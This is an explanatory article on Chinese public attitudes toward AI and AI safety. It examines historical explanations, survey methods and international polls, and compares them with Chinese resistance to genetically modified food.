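# Chinese attitudes toward technological change and AI risk

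## What the claim says and what would count as evidence

In international polls, Chinese respondents are more likely than people in most rich countries to call artificial intelligence (AI) beneficial and to say that they trust it. Chinese companies also build some of the world's most capable AI models, so Chinese views of the technology's dangers matter well beyond China. The relevant worries, called AI safety concerns, are that advanced AI could cause severe harm, either through misuse, such as designing a biological weapon, or through loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

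Observers often attribute the Chinese enthusiasm to recent history. In The Star's *Where are China's AI doomers?* (2026), a New York Times report republished in Malaysia, Chinese scholars, investors and entrepreneurs give the usual explanation that the country modernized so fast that many people are used to groundbreaking change, and that technology was key to that change. The report quotes the writer Afra Wang, whose grandmother once walked five hours to buy a clock and now shops online from her phone while delivery drones fly over her building. In The Ideas Letter's *The People's Republic of Techno-Optimists*, the technology analyst Selina Xu similarly describes older people who went from food ration coupons to mobile payments in less than a lifetime. *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, lists "a society accustomed to rapid change"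 as a possible reason, along with practical benefits and stronger legal safeguards.

The claim combines three statements: Chinese people lived through fast change, the change mostly did them good, and this experience is why they now accept AI. Nobody seriously disputes the first. The second holds for most people, though not for the millions who lost their jobs in the 1990s. The third is about cause, and a high poll number cannot establish it, because other causes would produce the same number. The Star's article lists several, including free and useful apps, heavy official promotion, censorship of bad news and national pride. In *China is scared of AI*, Chan (2026) argues that few people in China worry about extinction in particular because Chinese companies have less computing power and see slower progress, so they think AI is still a long way from rapidly improving itself. That belief is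 about engineering and could change within months.

Some evidence would separate these explanations. If familiarity with change explains Chinese attitudes toward AI, Chinese people should take to other new technologies about as readily, and a technology they resisted during the same decades would count against the claim. People who fared badly in the reform years should also be less enthusiastic about AI than those who did well. If they adopt it just as eagerly, something other than good experiences of change is influencing them.

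### Two opposite inferences

Some people conclude from the claim that acceptance leaves little room for safety concerns, because forty years of being served well by new technology have taught people to discount warnings about it. In *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?*, Corvino and Li (2024) reasoned similarly about the students they polled. In the version they published with the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, they wrote that respondents tended not to worry about AI in their daily lives, "likely owing to" their optimism about its benefits. They measured the optimism and the worry but inferred the link between them.

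Others conclude the reverse, that public acceptance of AI combined with a strong state makes safety rules easier to adopt. If few people see AI as an enemy, officials can present rules as a condition for everyone's use of the technology, without any side having to lose. Bequelin (2026) adds a political reason in *Shooting the Suns*. He argues that because the Communist Party insists that it leads everything, people in China see AI as a tool whose effects are the Party's responsibility, whereas Western governments and companies can blame history or the market. Corvino and Li's findings are also consistent with this view, since large majorities of their students expected AI to do more good than harm and wanted the government to regulate it. But settling the question would require knowing whether the most optimistic students wanted regulation more or less than their more pessimistic classmates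 did.

Cause and effect may also run the other way, with regulation making people more accepting of AI. Some Chinese parents told the Times that they let their children use AI toys because they believed the government would not permit harmful ones. A conspicuous failure of the rules could lead these parents to stop accepting the toys.

Confidence in the state has a drawback as a basis for AI safety policy. In a New York Times report published by The Straits Times as *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), Lily Kuo writes that Beijing might respond to a rogue AI by switching it off, shutting down the internet and detaining whoever was responsible. People who believe this would work will readily accept AI rules, but they will also find it hard to imagine losing control of AI.

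### Four attitudes that polls run together

Much of the disagreement comes from treating several attitudes as one. Lin, a hypothetical respondent, is a 38-year-old accountant in Chengdu. She uses an AI assistant every day, and she retrained without complaint when her firm changed its software last year. She shows acceptance of technological change, which is the willingness to adopt new technology and live with the disruption it brings. When a pollster asks whether AI does more good than harm, she says yes. Her answer measures perceived net benefit, not how large she thinks the possible harm is.

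Lin's risk attitude is separate, and consists of how likely and how serious she thinks a harm is and how much of it she will tolerate for a gain. She thinks there is a one in twenty chance that AI ends in disaster, and this bothers her. Her trust in whoever manages the risk is also separate. She trusts the central government to step in but does not trust the company that makes her AI assistant.

Some invented numbers show how these answers fit together. If a good outcome scores +10 and the disaster scores −100, Lin's expectation is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5. This is above zero, so she tells the pollster that AI does more good than harm. Her neighbor, who thinks disaster impossible, gives the same answer. A rule that halved the chance of disaster and had no drawbacks would raise Lin's expectation to 0.975 × 10 − 0.025 × 100 = 7.25, so she should want it. If the rule also slowed AI down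 and shrank the good outcome, she should still want it unless it removed more than a little over a quarter of the benefits. Real people don't do sums like this, but optimism is compatible with wanting safety rules, and support for a rule with no drawbacks is poor evidence of support for one with large drawbacks.

Trust needs the most care of the four because it depends so heavily on what is being trusted. *Zakaj Kitajsko manj skrbi distopija umetne inteligence kot ZDA?* (2026), from the Slovenian news site 24ur, reports that a business student in Beijing told CNN the government was fully capable of managing the risks of AI, which is trust in a regulator. An interviewee in Melbourne Asia Review's *Which AI do you trust?* preferred the Chinese model DeepSeek for ordinary use, fearing that ChatGPT would pass data to the American government, but switched to ChatGPT to complain about the university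 because they feared the Chinese government. A single score for "trust in AI" could not describe this person, whose choice of model depended on which government they feared in each case.

Receptiveness to AI safety can also mean finding a safety concern plausible, supporting rules to address it, or accepting slower development to reduce it. A person can do any of these without the others, and each requires more sacrifice than the last. Agreeing that AI might escape control requires none. Supporting a rule means accepting a burden, at least for those who must obey it, and is evidence of concern only about the harm the rule addresses. Wanting deepfakes labeled, for example, does not show concern about loss of control. Accepting slower development means giving up income, convenience or national standing.

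Chinese policy in September 2026 shows why these distinctions matter. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) reports that China's internet regulator has warned in writing of AI competing with humanity for control, and that Beijing has had AI rules for years, but that the people building and regulating Chinese models have no intention of slowing down while the United States presses ahead. On this record, whether China "takes AI safety seriously" depends on what the phrase means. The answer is fairly clearly yes if it means finding the risk plausible, and clearly no if it means slowing development. If it means having rules, the answer depends on what the rules are for.

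### Anquan

The purpose of a Chinese rule can be hard to determine because one word, *anquan* (安全), covers both "safety" and "security". In English, safety suggests accidents and harm, while security suggests threats from an adversary or, for a government, threats to the state and public order. Sixth Tone, an English-language news site based in Shanghai, notes that policy documents and industry papers sometimes leave unclear which meaning applies.

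Translators have to decide whether to write "security", "safety" or both, and their choices shape what foreign readers think China worries about. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), an English version of a Chinese think tank's white paper, uses "security issues" in a passage that traces public concern about AI from Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics to Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. Most English speakers would call those safety issues. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) used both words for another document from the same year. The title, *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)* (2019), has only "security", while the summary underneath has "security and safety".

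Foreign readers can also read official texts too generously, assuming that officials who mention "AI safety" share their concerns. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Party's political goals remain central to the state's idea of *anquan*, and that parts of this idea are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. For example, a Chinese censor would consider a chatbot that discusses the 1989 Tiananmen protests an *anquan* failure, but few Western safety researchers would consider it a failure.

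"Existential risk", the English term for threats to the survival of humanity, causes similar trouble. Gittings (2025), in *Existential Risk*, finds that the usual Chinese rendering, *shengcun fengxian* (生存风险, roughly "survival risk"), occurs mostly in translations and summaries of foreign research. Gittings also identifies an official English text that is stronger than the Chinese original. A 2023 document from the State Council, China's cabinet, calls the survival of civilization an "existential issue" in English, but the Chinese adjective, *xianshi* (现实), means only "actual" or "realistic". The passage is still stark in both languages, since it asks whether human civilization can survive. However, a count of how often Chinese officials say "existential" will partly reflect their translators' word choices.

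Vocabulary is weak evidence of attitudes toward AI. Bequelin observes that the Chinese word for "artificial" combines the characters for "person" and "work", and suggests that this makes AI sound continuous with other things people make. That may be true, but the English word also comes from a Latin word for craftsmanship, and many Americans still worry about AI.

### Science as national salvation

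The official faith in science is older than the Communist Party. It grew out of what Chinese people call the Century of Humiliation, which began with the Opium Wars of the mid-nineteenth century, when foreign powers repeatedly defeated and plundered the Qing empire. Reformers asked how to "save the nation", and many blamed Chinese culture. Kang Youwei, who fled abroad after the Hundred Days' Reform failed in 1898, decided that the problem was material. In *Saving the Nation Through Material Means*, as Bequelin recounts, he urged the state to send students to more advanced countries and to apply what they learned to industry, machinery and the navy. His fellow exile Liang Qichao expressed the same hope in an unfinished 1902 novel, *The Future of New China*, which opens in 2062 with foreign dignitaries gathered in Nanjing to celebrate a prosperous Chinese superpower.

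The fear behind that hope survives in a slogan that Chinese schoolchildren still learn, *luohou jiu yao aida* (落后就要挨打), "those who fall behind get beaten". In the magazine Asterisk, Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, traces it to a 1931 remark by Stalin that Mao Zedong adapted in 1956.

Mao's record is evidence against an unbroken official devotion to science. In 1957 he promised to overtake Britain, but he then put ideology above expertise, and his campaigns persecuted scientists and shut schools and universities. The modern official faith in science dates from 1978, when Deng Xiaoping came to power and made science and technology the driver of his other modernizations, in agriculture, industry and defense. Deng considered technology a "productive force" in its own right. By Bequelin's figures, the economy then grew roughly a hundredfold in four decades, and output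 per person grew nearly fiftyfold.

This history gives people two different reasons to accept AI. Deng-era growth gave them grounds to think that technology makes life better. The slogan gives them grounds to think that refusing it is ruinous, which they can believe even if they expect AI to harm them. Qian thinks much of what outsiders take for enthusiasm comes from this second reason. The difference matters a great deal for safety, because the fear of falling behind is a direct reason to oppose slower development. In Lin's calculation, it adds a large further downside to any delay. Xu finds that both state and society feel unable to slow down, for fear of sliding back toward the Century of Humiliation. But people with this fear can still find a danger plausible, or support rules that don't slow development. Rebecca Arcesati, commenting on a set of translated policy texts in Arcesati and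 Creemers, *Chinese Assessments of AI*, describes security and development as aims that both reinforce each other and compete.

### How surveys in China can mislead

Most of what outsiders know about Chinese opinion on AI comes from polls, and many of those use online panels, pools of internet users whom companies pay to answer surveys. In China, panel members are usually more urban and educated than the general population. They also use apps for much of daily life, so these polls might overstate the country's enthusiasm for AI. The polls could also overstate its anxiety about jobs if many panel members are office workers, because today's AI threatens desk work first. *How Chinese make sense of the AI future*, a 2026 article in the ChinaTalk newsletter, estimates that about 72 percent of Chinese workers do jobs that require their physical presence, compared with 47 percent of American workers.

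A possibly bigger problem is that some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads to them, and this tendency varies between countries. If a survey contains only favorable statements about AI, these people look optimistic. Careful pollsters include unfavorable statements as well. When the same people agree that AI excites them and that it makes them nervous, they may feel both, or they may just be agreeing with each statement they hear.

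Self-censorship is harder to check. AI is national policy in China, and censors have deleted posts about crashes of self-driving cars. Respondents have reason to be careful, though probably more so when asked whether they trust the government than whether a chatbot saves them time. Scientists face the same pressure when they speak publicly. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on three prominent researchers, sensibly argues that experts seldom contradict a settled Party line but have considerable freedom where the leadership is undecided, so what they choose to talk about in those cases is some indication of what they believe.

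The absence of protest is no more reliable a guide to Chinese attitudes than what people say, because workers cannot vote on AI policy or form independent unions, and homeowners have little power to block a building project. A student who did fieldwork in Guizhou, a province with many data centers, told ChinaTalk that residents showed neither hostility nor much pride, and mostly said that the buildings made no difference to ordinary people like them. These residents accept the technology in the sense that they live with it, but it would be a mistake to assume they admire it.

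Even a frank answer from a well-chosen respondent may be hard to interpret. Qian points out that a person who says she trusts AI might mean that she trusts the technology, or its output, or that it will bring opportunities she must not miss. "Beneficial" is also ambiguous. Chinese families long considered English lessons beneficial because English stood for modernity and the future, whether or not their children ever used it. Questions about rules have the same weakness. When Corvino and Li asked about making an "ethics, safety, and governance framework" mandatory for large models used in social services, 90.81 percent of the students said yes. The question was so loosely worded that it is hard to know what they were agreeing to, or to think of a reason to say no.

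These faults matter most when people compare a Chinese percentage with an American one, which is the most common use of the polls. They matter less for comparisons within a single survey. If a researcher randomly splits a panel in half and shows each half a different version of a proposed rule, both halves contain the same sort of people, equally agreeable and cautious, so a gap between their answers must come largely from the differences between the versions. The panel may still not represent the country, but at least the respondents are reacting to something specific.

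## What international polls show about Chinese enthusiasm for AI

The most widely quoted figures come from the AI Monitor, a yearly survey that the polling company Ipsos has run since 2022. Ipsos asks people whether they agree with a series of statements, including "Products and services using artificial intelligence make me excited" and the same statement with "nervous" in place of "excited". In 2026, 83 percent of Chinese respondents agreed that AI products excite them, compared with 36 percent in Australia. The Chinese share was the highest in *AI in Asia* (2026), Ipsos' summary of the Asia-Pacific results.

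The previous survey ran from March 21 to April 4, 2025, and covered 23,216 adults in 30 countries. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index, tracks the Ipsos answers over time. Across all countries, the share who think AI products have more benefits than drawbacks rose from 52 percent in 2022 to 59 percent in 2025. The share who feel nervous about them rose faster, from 39 to 52 percent. Agreement about the benefits rose nine points in China over those years, compared with twelve in Germany and ten in France. China's lead over Europe is therefore older than the recent boom in chatbots. Ipsos supplied the Chinese data to Stanford separately, so it may not appear in Ipsos' own 2025 report.

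For *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025), the American public relations firm Edelman surveyed about a thousand people in each of five countries in October 2025. Respondents rated their trust in AI on a nine-point scale, and Edelman counted the top four points as trust. By that measure, 87 percent of Chinese respondents trusted AI, against 32 percent of Americans. The gap was smaller in late 2024, when an Edelman survey found trust at 72 percent in China and the same 32 percent in the United States, figures reported in Axios' *Trust in AI is much higher in China than in the U.S.* (2025).

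Edelman also asked how people felt about the growing use of AI, with five possible answers: resistant, hesitant, comfortable, enthusiastic and passionate. In China, 54 percent chose enthusiastic or passionate, and 10 percent chose resistant or hesitant. Since 87 percent trusted AI, at least 33 percent trusted it without being enthusiastic or passionate about its growing use. Most of them were probably comfortable with it, which is close to what acceptance of technological change means here.

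The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG ran the broadest of these surveys, questioning 48,340 people in 47 countries and publishing the results in 2025. According to a New York Times article reprinted in DT Next, an Indian newspaper, 69 percent of their Chinese respondents said AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 percent of Americans. "Risks" is a stronger word than Ipsos' "drawbacks", but both questions measure perceived net benefit, so Lin, the accountant who sees a one in twenty chance of disaster, would say yes to either.

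| Share of respondents (%) | China | United States | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust AI (Edelman, October 2025) | 87 | 32 | 52 |
| Enthusiastic or passionate about its growing use (Edelman) | 54 | 17 | 28 |
| Resistant or hesitant about its growing use (Edelman) | 10 | 49 | 34 |
| Use AI at work at least weekly (Edelman, employees only) | 60 | 37 | 47 |
| Say benefits outweigh risks (KPMG and Melbourne, 2025) | 69 | 35 | – |
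| Expect AI to save them time (Ipsos, 2025) | 78 | – | 56 |

The averages in the Edelman rows cover only Brazil, China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States.

### Excited, not very nervous, and not always trusting

Two other Ipsos findings help put the 83 percent figure in context. In 2025 fewer than half of Chinese respondents said that AI products made them nervous, and in 2026 Ipsos described India and Thailand, where 63 and 61 percent were nervous, as "much more nervous" than China. Ipsos also found that 79 percent of Chinese respondents do not always trust AI tools but use them anyway, the highest share in the region, ahead of Indonesia at 76 percent and Malaysia at 72 percent.

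If the same people answered both questions, 17 percent did not say they were excited about AI and 21 percent did not say they used AI tools they don't always trust. Together, these groups make up at most 38 percent of the sample, so at least 62 percent of Chinese respondents said both that they were excited and that they used tools they don't always trust. Similarly, if, for example, 40 percent were nervous, at least 23 percent would have to be both nervous and excited, because only 17 percent did not say they were excited.

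So most of the enthusiasts have doubts. But to agree with the statement about trust, a person must both use AI tools and sometimes distrust them. Someone who never uses AI cannot sensibly agree, however much they dislike it. A country with many users will therefore score high, so China's score does not show that the Chinese are the most suspicious people in Asia. Australia's 52 percent may partly reflect Australians who don't use the tools.

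The 79 percent also doesn't contradict Edelman's finding that 87 percent of Chinese respondents trust AI. Edelman counts a person who picks six on a nine-point scale as trusting, and "not always" is a weak reservation, since most people trust their doctor without believing that she is always right.

None of these questions is about a particular harm. A respondent who doesn't always trust a chatbot may have caught it inventing a legal case, and a nervous one may be thinking of her job, her children or her data. The answers show that people can be enthusiastic about AI and still doubt that the tools are reliable, but they don't show how many people find loss of control plausible.

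### China and its neighbors

If Chinese history explains Chinese enthusiasm, countries with other histories should be less enthusiastic. The table shows the 2026 Ipsos results alongside two other kinds of attitude. The column on regulating AI comes from Ipsos' 2025 survey, which Stanford HAI reproduces without a figure for China. The last two columns come from Edelman (2026), which surveyed 33,938 people in 28 countries in October and November 2025, including 1,200 in China.

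| Share of respondents (%) | Excited about AI | Trust their government to regulate AI | Trust their government to do what is right | Think the next generation will be better off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 83 | – | 86 | 56 |
| India | 79 | 65 | 75 | 53 |
| Thailand | 77 | 70 | 57 | 36 |
| Indonesia | 76 | 76 | 68 | 56 |
| South Korea | 74 | 46 | 50 | 23 |
| Malaysia | 71 | 73 | 72 | 39 |
| Singapore | 61 | 81 | 76 | 31 |
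| Australia | 36 | 46 | 53 | 22 |

China ranks first for excitement about AI in the 2025 survey, four points ahead of India. The survey averaged fewer than 800 respondents per country, and with samples of that size, chance alone could produce most of that lead. China is nine points ahead of South Korea and 47 ahead of Australia, so on excitement it belongs to a large group of Asian countries.

"Asian" is still a poor name for the pattern, because Japan doesn't fit it. Ipsos found relatively little excitement or nervousness there. Singapore is lukewarm, with 61 percent excited and 58 percent nervous. "Fast-growing economies" is also a poor name, because three quarters of South Koreans are excited about AI, even though their country is rich and they are gloomy about the future. Only 14 percent of them, however, think AI will improve the job market.

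South Korea, Singapore and Japan all grew rich quickly in the second half of the twentieth century, so they are useful for testing the idea that people who have lived through rapid change take easily to AI. The idea fits South Korea well, Singapore moderately and Japan badly. An upheaval within living memory may help people accept new technology, but it evidently isn't enough on its own.

China stands out more for how calm people are about AI than for how excited they are. Indians and Thais are about as excited as the Chinese, but most of them are also nervous. Ipsos groups China with Indonesia and South Korea as countries with a lot of enthusiasm and less unease. The Chinese are also the most likely to say that AI will improve their country's economy, at 77 percent, followed by Indians at 65 percent.

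Western opinion about AI, rather than Chinese opinion, may be the exception that needs explaining. Diego-Rosell (2026), in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, reports for the polling company Gallup that optimism about AI outweighs concern across 37 countries, while people in Western countries are highly worried. In the AI Index, people in North America and most of Europe are also among the least excited about AI and the most nervous.

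### Pew's missing country

The other large survey of 2026 cannot settle the matter because it did not interview anyone in China. Between February 8 and May 13, 2026, the Pew Research Center, an American polling institute, asked 45,658 people in 37 places what they thought of China. Pew's *Views of China and Xi Are Improving Globally* (2026) lists India, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea and Thailand among those places.

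This is a loss, because Pew's question is harder to answer agreeably than Ipsos's. Pew asks whether people are more excited than concerned about AI in daily life, more concerned than excited, or both equally. Pew Research Center's *Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries* (2026) reports that a median of 14 percent were more excited in high-income countries and 13 percent in middle-income ones. Those middle-income countries include India, Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand, where more than 70 percent told Ipsos that AI excited them.

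Most of the difference probably comes from how the two pollsters classify mixed feelings and whom they reach. Ipsos counts people who are both excited and nervous as excited, whereas Pew puts them in the middle category. In the median middle-income country in Pew's survey, 28 percent had heard nothing at all about AI, and such people seldom sign up for online surveys like Ipsos's.

No one knows how China would score on Pew's question. Many of the 83 percent could choose the middle category, as people seem to have done elsewhere. But if Chinese respondents really are less nervous than Indians and Thais, fewer of them would choose it, and China might look more unusual in Pew's survey than it does in Ipsos's.

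### Who answers

Online panels represent some populations better than others. Edelman notes that where few people use the internet, its samples are younger, more urban and richer than the population. By that standard, China's sample should be one of the more representative, since 92 percent of Chinese people are online, about the same as in the United States. The figure is 73 percent in Indonesia and 56 percent in India.

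However, not everyone who is online joins a survey panel, and the figures on AI use at work suggest that Chinese panels overrepresent office workers. In the KPMG and Melbourne survey, more than 80 percent of Chinese employees said they used AI at work regularly or semi-regularly. That is hard to reconcile with ChinaTalk's estimate that most Chinese workers do jobs requiring their physical presence. Edelman's figure of 60 percent for weekly use is lower but still seems high. Stanford HAI also points out that employees in poorer countries report more AI use in the KPMG and Melbourne survey, while population-wide data show adoption rising with national income.

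Skewed panels probably inflate the Chinese figures without creating the whole gap. The Melbourne researchers found that differences between countries remained after they adjusted for age and education. This adjustment can't correct for every way panel members are unusual, such as an interest in new gadgets, but it removes the most obvious objection.

Chinese respondents' tendency to give high trust ratings in general may distort the results more. In Edelman's surveys, they trust AI (87 percent) about as much as the government (86), business (83) and the media (81). Americans single AI out more, trusting it less (32 percent) than business (54), the media (44) or the government (39).

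Chinese respondents also gave high ratings to every group when Edelman asked whom they trusted to tell them the truth about generative AI. Of those surveyed, 88 percent trusted friends and family, 87 percent scientists, 84 percent technology influencers and 83 percent chief executives. Only eight points separated the highest and lowest of the eleven groups. American answers ranged from 71 percent for friends and family to 27 percent for influencers. Either Chinese respondents believe almost everyone, or many of them habitually choose high numbers, in which case a figure such as 87 percent is weak evidence of their views on AI in particular.

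### How freely they answer

Edelman works with its survey partner's lawyers to decide which questions are too sensitive to ask in each country. It asked Chinese respondents whether they trusted the government to do what is right, but not the follow-up questions on whether government is competent, honest or fair. In the AI survey, it also did not ask them whether government leaders or regulators tell the truth about the technology. Edelman therefore reports very high trust in the state, but its surveys provide almost no evidence of the reasons for that trust.

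The best-known evidence that the number is too high comes from *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024), by the political scientists Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick. They used list experiments, which let researchers estimate how many people hold a view without any individual revealing theirs. Researchers split a sample at random. One half sees, for example, three harmless statements and reports only how many are true. The other half sees the same three plus a sensitive one, such as a statement of support for the Communist Party. If the first half reports 1.5 true statements on average and the second half 2.1, about 60 percent of people must agree with the sensitive statement.

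When Carter, Carter and Schick asked directly, more than 90 percent of respondents supported the Party. In their list experiments, support was between 50 and 70 percent, which they consider an upper limit because some people may not trust the lists either. Taking the same 20 to 40 points off Edelman's 86 percent would leave Chinese trust in government between 46 and 66 percent. That would still be higher than the American 39 percent, but ordinary, roughly between Brazil's and Indonesia's scores. The calculation is crude, since supporting a party is different from trusting a government.

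The Ipsos results suggest that people feel free to criticize AI, so the same discount should not apply to answers about it. Seventy-nine percent of Chinese respondents agreed that they don't always trust AI tools, which a frightened respondent would be unlikely to admit. Someone who agrees with every statement would agree with that one too, but would also agree that AI makes them nervous, and in 2025 most Chinese respondents did not. Fear and politeness each affect some of the answers, but neither could produce the whole pattern.

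### Explanations

Trust in the state is a much weaker explanation for enthusiasm about AI across Asia than it seems when China is compared only with the United States. Only half of South Koreans trust their government to do what is right, and fewer than half trust it to regulate AI, but they are nearly as excited about AI as Indonesians, who trust their government far more. Singaporeans are the most confident in Asia that their government will regulate AI responsibly, yet 58 percent of them are nervous about AI. In Brazil, 67 percent of people trust AI, but only 45 percent trust the government. Confidence in the state may well reassure people in China, as it did the parents who bought AI toys, but people elsewhere can be enthusiastic without it.

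Favorable media coverage faces a similar objection. The Times article that DT Next reprinted describes state media comparing taxi drivers' fears for their jobs to the Luddites, the English workers who smashed textile machines. It also says a hashtag about foreigners praising Seedance 2.0, a Chinese video generator, became a leading trend on Chinese social media. Such coverage must have some influence. But South Koreans and Indians have much freer access to bad news about AI and are almost as excited, so excitement about AI doesn't require censorship.

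Edelman listed thirteen changes that might make people more enthusiastic about generative AI, including better training, more evidence of benefits and fewer "nightmare scenarios" in the media. Fewer nightmare scenarios ranked last in all five countries, at 62 percent in China and 38 percent in the United States. The ranking may understate the media's influence, though, because people are poor judges of what influences them, and a Chinese reader who rarely sees an alarming story has little reason to wish for fewer.

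One explanation for Chinese enthusiasm is economic growth, either expected or past. Ipsos favored expected growth in 2025, writing in *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* that excitement "seems tied to economic outlooks". Recent Chinese results don't fit this explanation well. The share of Chinese respondents who thought the next generation would be better off fell 13 points in one year, to 56 percent, but enthusiasm for AI shows no sign of a similar drop. India had the same fall and remains just as keen. Pew also found that national income is much less closely related to concern and excitement about AI than to expectations about jobs and inequality. People who worry about the economy may pin more of their hopes on AI, which would reverse the usual argument.

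The version about the past has better support, mainly from the answers of older people. In most rich countries, they trust AI much less than young people do. In Britain, 59 percent of adults under 35 trust it, compared with 18 percent of those over 54. In the United States the figures are 40 and 23 percent, and in China they are 88 and 86 percent. The Chinese who have seen the most change are about as trusting as those who grew up with smartphones, as the theory of a society used to rapid change predicts. This is the best evidence for that theory in any of the polls, but it is weakened because Chinese respondents give high marks to nearly everything, and because people over 54 who join online panels are less typical of their generation.

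The remaining explanation is that Chinese people find AI useful. In 2025, 78 percent of Chinese respondents expected AI to save them time, 22 points above the international average. When Edelman asked people who use AI less than once a month why they don't use it more, 43 percent of Americans said they did not trust it, compared with 5 percent of Chinese respondents. Among the Chinese respondents, 23 percent said they had no opportunity to use it. Chinese companies and officials are working to create more opportunities. Alibaba, ByteDance and the delivery company Meituan compete fiercely to put AI into their apps, and the government's August 2025 AI+ plan aims for AI to reach more than 70 percent of Chinese society by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030.

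Cause and effect are hard to separate here, because people who like AI use it more and find more uses for it. In the four other countries Edelman surveyed, trust was 36 to 45 points higher among people who said AI had helped them understand complex ideas than among those who had noticed no effect. Some of the people it helped surely trusted it already. Americans have had chatbots at least as good as China's for years, but their trust in AI has barely moved since 2023, so access to a useful tool is not enough to win people over. Chinese users also seem more willing to treat a new technology as an ordinary convenience, though polls about AI alone can't show whether they see other technologies the same way.

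## Genetically modified food, a technology the Chinese public resisted

In 2019 Gallup asked 150,000 people in 142 countries whether AI, nuclear power and genetically modified (GM) food would each mostly help or mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years. Lloyd's Register Foundation (2019), a British safety charity, paid for the survey, called the World Risk Poll. GM food comes from plants or animals into which scientists have inserted genes, usually from another species, for example to make a crop resist insects.

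In Eastern Asia, 17 percent said GM food would mostly help and 50 percent said it would mostly harm. For AI, 59 percent said it would mostly help and 11 percent said it would mostly harm. In China, only 9 percent expected AI to do mostly harm, the lowest share in the world. But Chinese respondents worried slightly more about GM food than the world average of 48 percent, according to Zhang's (2020) report for the state broadcaster CGTN, *British charity research shows people in China feel safer*.

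A habit of giving agreeable answers can't explain this, because the same people answered both questions and the wording was the same. General openness to technology can't explain much of it either. In Northern America 60 percent expected harm from GM food, ten points more than in Eastern Asia, whereas the gap on AI was 36 points. Even if openness accounts for all ten points, most of the AI gap comes from something about AI.

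### From early investment to cautious planting

The Chinese state backed GM crops early, paying for much of the research and approving GM cotton for commercial planting in 1997. In 2002, the year labels on GM food became compulsory, a survey in five provinces found that 57 percent of people supported GM food and 11 percent opposed it. *Public perception of genetically-modified (GM) food* (Cui and Shoemaker, 2018) compares 17 surveys, of which this is the oldest. Supporters outnumbered opponents in nearly all the surveys from before 2012 and in none from 2012 onward.

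The argument became fierce after late 2009, when the Ministry of Agriculture issued safety certificates for two types of insect-resistant rice and for a maize meant as animal feed. A certificate does not allow farmers to plant the crop, since each variety needs a further approval before companies can sell the seed. But Li, Pang and Yu (2026) recount in *Scientific, social, ecological rationality and public attitudes toward genetically modified food* that people took the rice certificates as the first step toward GM staple foods. The online dispute soon spread from food safety to control of China's food supply and even national survival, and officials and scientists were slow to respond.

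The opponents got a real scandal in August 2012, when the American Journal of Clinical Nutrition published a study of Golden Rice, which is engineered to contain beta-carotene, a source of vitamin A. A team led from Tufts University in the United States had fed the rice to schoolchildren in Hunan province. Chinese investigators found that the team had not told the parents it was genetically modified. Several Chinese officials lost their posts, and the journal later retracted the paper. Nobody showed that the rice had hurt the children, but the concealment fitted the story that foreigners were experimenting on the Chinese.

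The best-known dispute, in 2013, was between the television host Cui Yongyuan, who opposed GM food, and the science writer Fang Zhouzi, who defended it. Cui also made and circulated a documentary about the dangers. *From Mind to Mouth*, a study of how Chinese people talk about GM food, reports that the share who considered it safe fell from 35 percent in 2002 to 13 percent in 2012. The study attributes this drop to the dispute, even though the drop happened before 2013.

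Many people had stopped deferring to officials on GM food before the celebrities took up the subject. *Attitudes in China about Crops and Foods Developed by Biotechnology* reports two surveys, one from 2007–08 and one from 2010. Between them, the share of consumers who did not support GM food rose from 26 to 32 percent, and the share who said they would follow the government's recommendation fell from 28 to 15 percent.

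While the public resisted GM food, most Chinese people were eating GM ingredients, largely through imported soybeans. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2019) found in *The Chinese public's awareness and attitudes toward genetically modified foods* that about 60 percent did not know they usually bought or ate them. Public resistance made GM rice politically awkward but did not require most people to change their diet.

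Planting resumed with crops that mostly become animal feed or cooking oil. China allowed pilot planting of GM soybeans in 2021 and has allowed controlled planting nationwide since 2024 (Ma, *How Will China's Genetically Modified Soybean Adoption Impact the Soybean Market?*). Analysts and executives expected GM maize to cover between 2.7 and 3.3 million hectares in 2025, up from about 0.7 million the year before (Chu and Cao, *China ramps up GM corn planting*, 2025). By November 2026 regulators had approved 219 GM maize varieties, 59 of them that year, according to figures from the seed company Dabeinong (每日经济新闻, *大北农：全国累计通过审定的转基因玉米品种中，使用公司性状的品种占比约60.73%*, 2026).

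Roughly fifteen years passed between the 2009 certificates and the large-scale planting of GM maize. China slowed down a technology that its leaders wanted, and public opinion was one reason. Chu and Cao list it alongside tight state controls and disappointing trials, and nobody can say how much of the delay each one caused. Shoppers also gave up nothing they would have noticed during the delay.

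### What people told the surveyors

Cui and Shoemaker's survey is the most cited on the subject, and its method was unusual. Kai Cui taught a course on investment and finance, and between May and October 2016 he handed questionnaires to the people attending it at 38 venues. He collected 2,063 usable ones, from 193 cities and all 31 provinces of mainland China. Of these respondents, 11.9 percent supported GM food, 41.4 percent opposed it and 46.7 percent were neutral. (The paper's abstract swaps the last two figures.)

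The survey's respondents attended finance courses and were not typical of the public. Nearly three quarters had been to college, and one in eight lived in a household earning more than a million yuan a year. In that richest group, 52 percent opposed genetically modified food, compared with 34 percent in the poorest, so the survey probably overstates national opposition.

Two of the survey's most quoted results should be read with the original wording in its questionnaire, *Survey About the Safety of GM Food*. The first concerns the rumor that GM technology from the United States was bioterrorism aimed at China. The 13.8 percent who "agreed" chose an answer saying that a patriot should be against GM food, which a person could believe without believing the rumor. Another 54.4 percent said that the debate should rest on science, and the rest had no idea.

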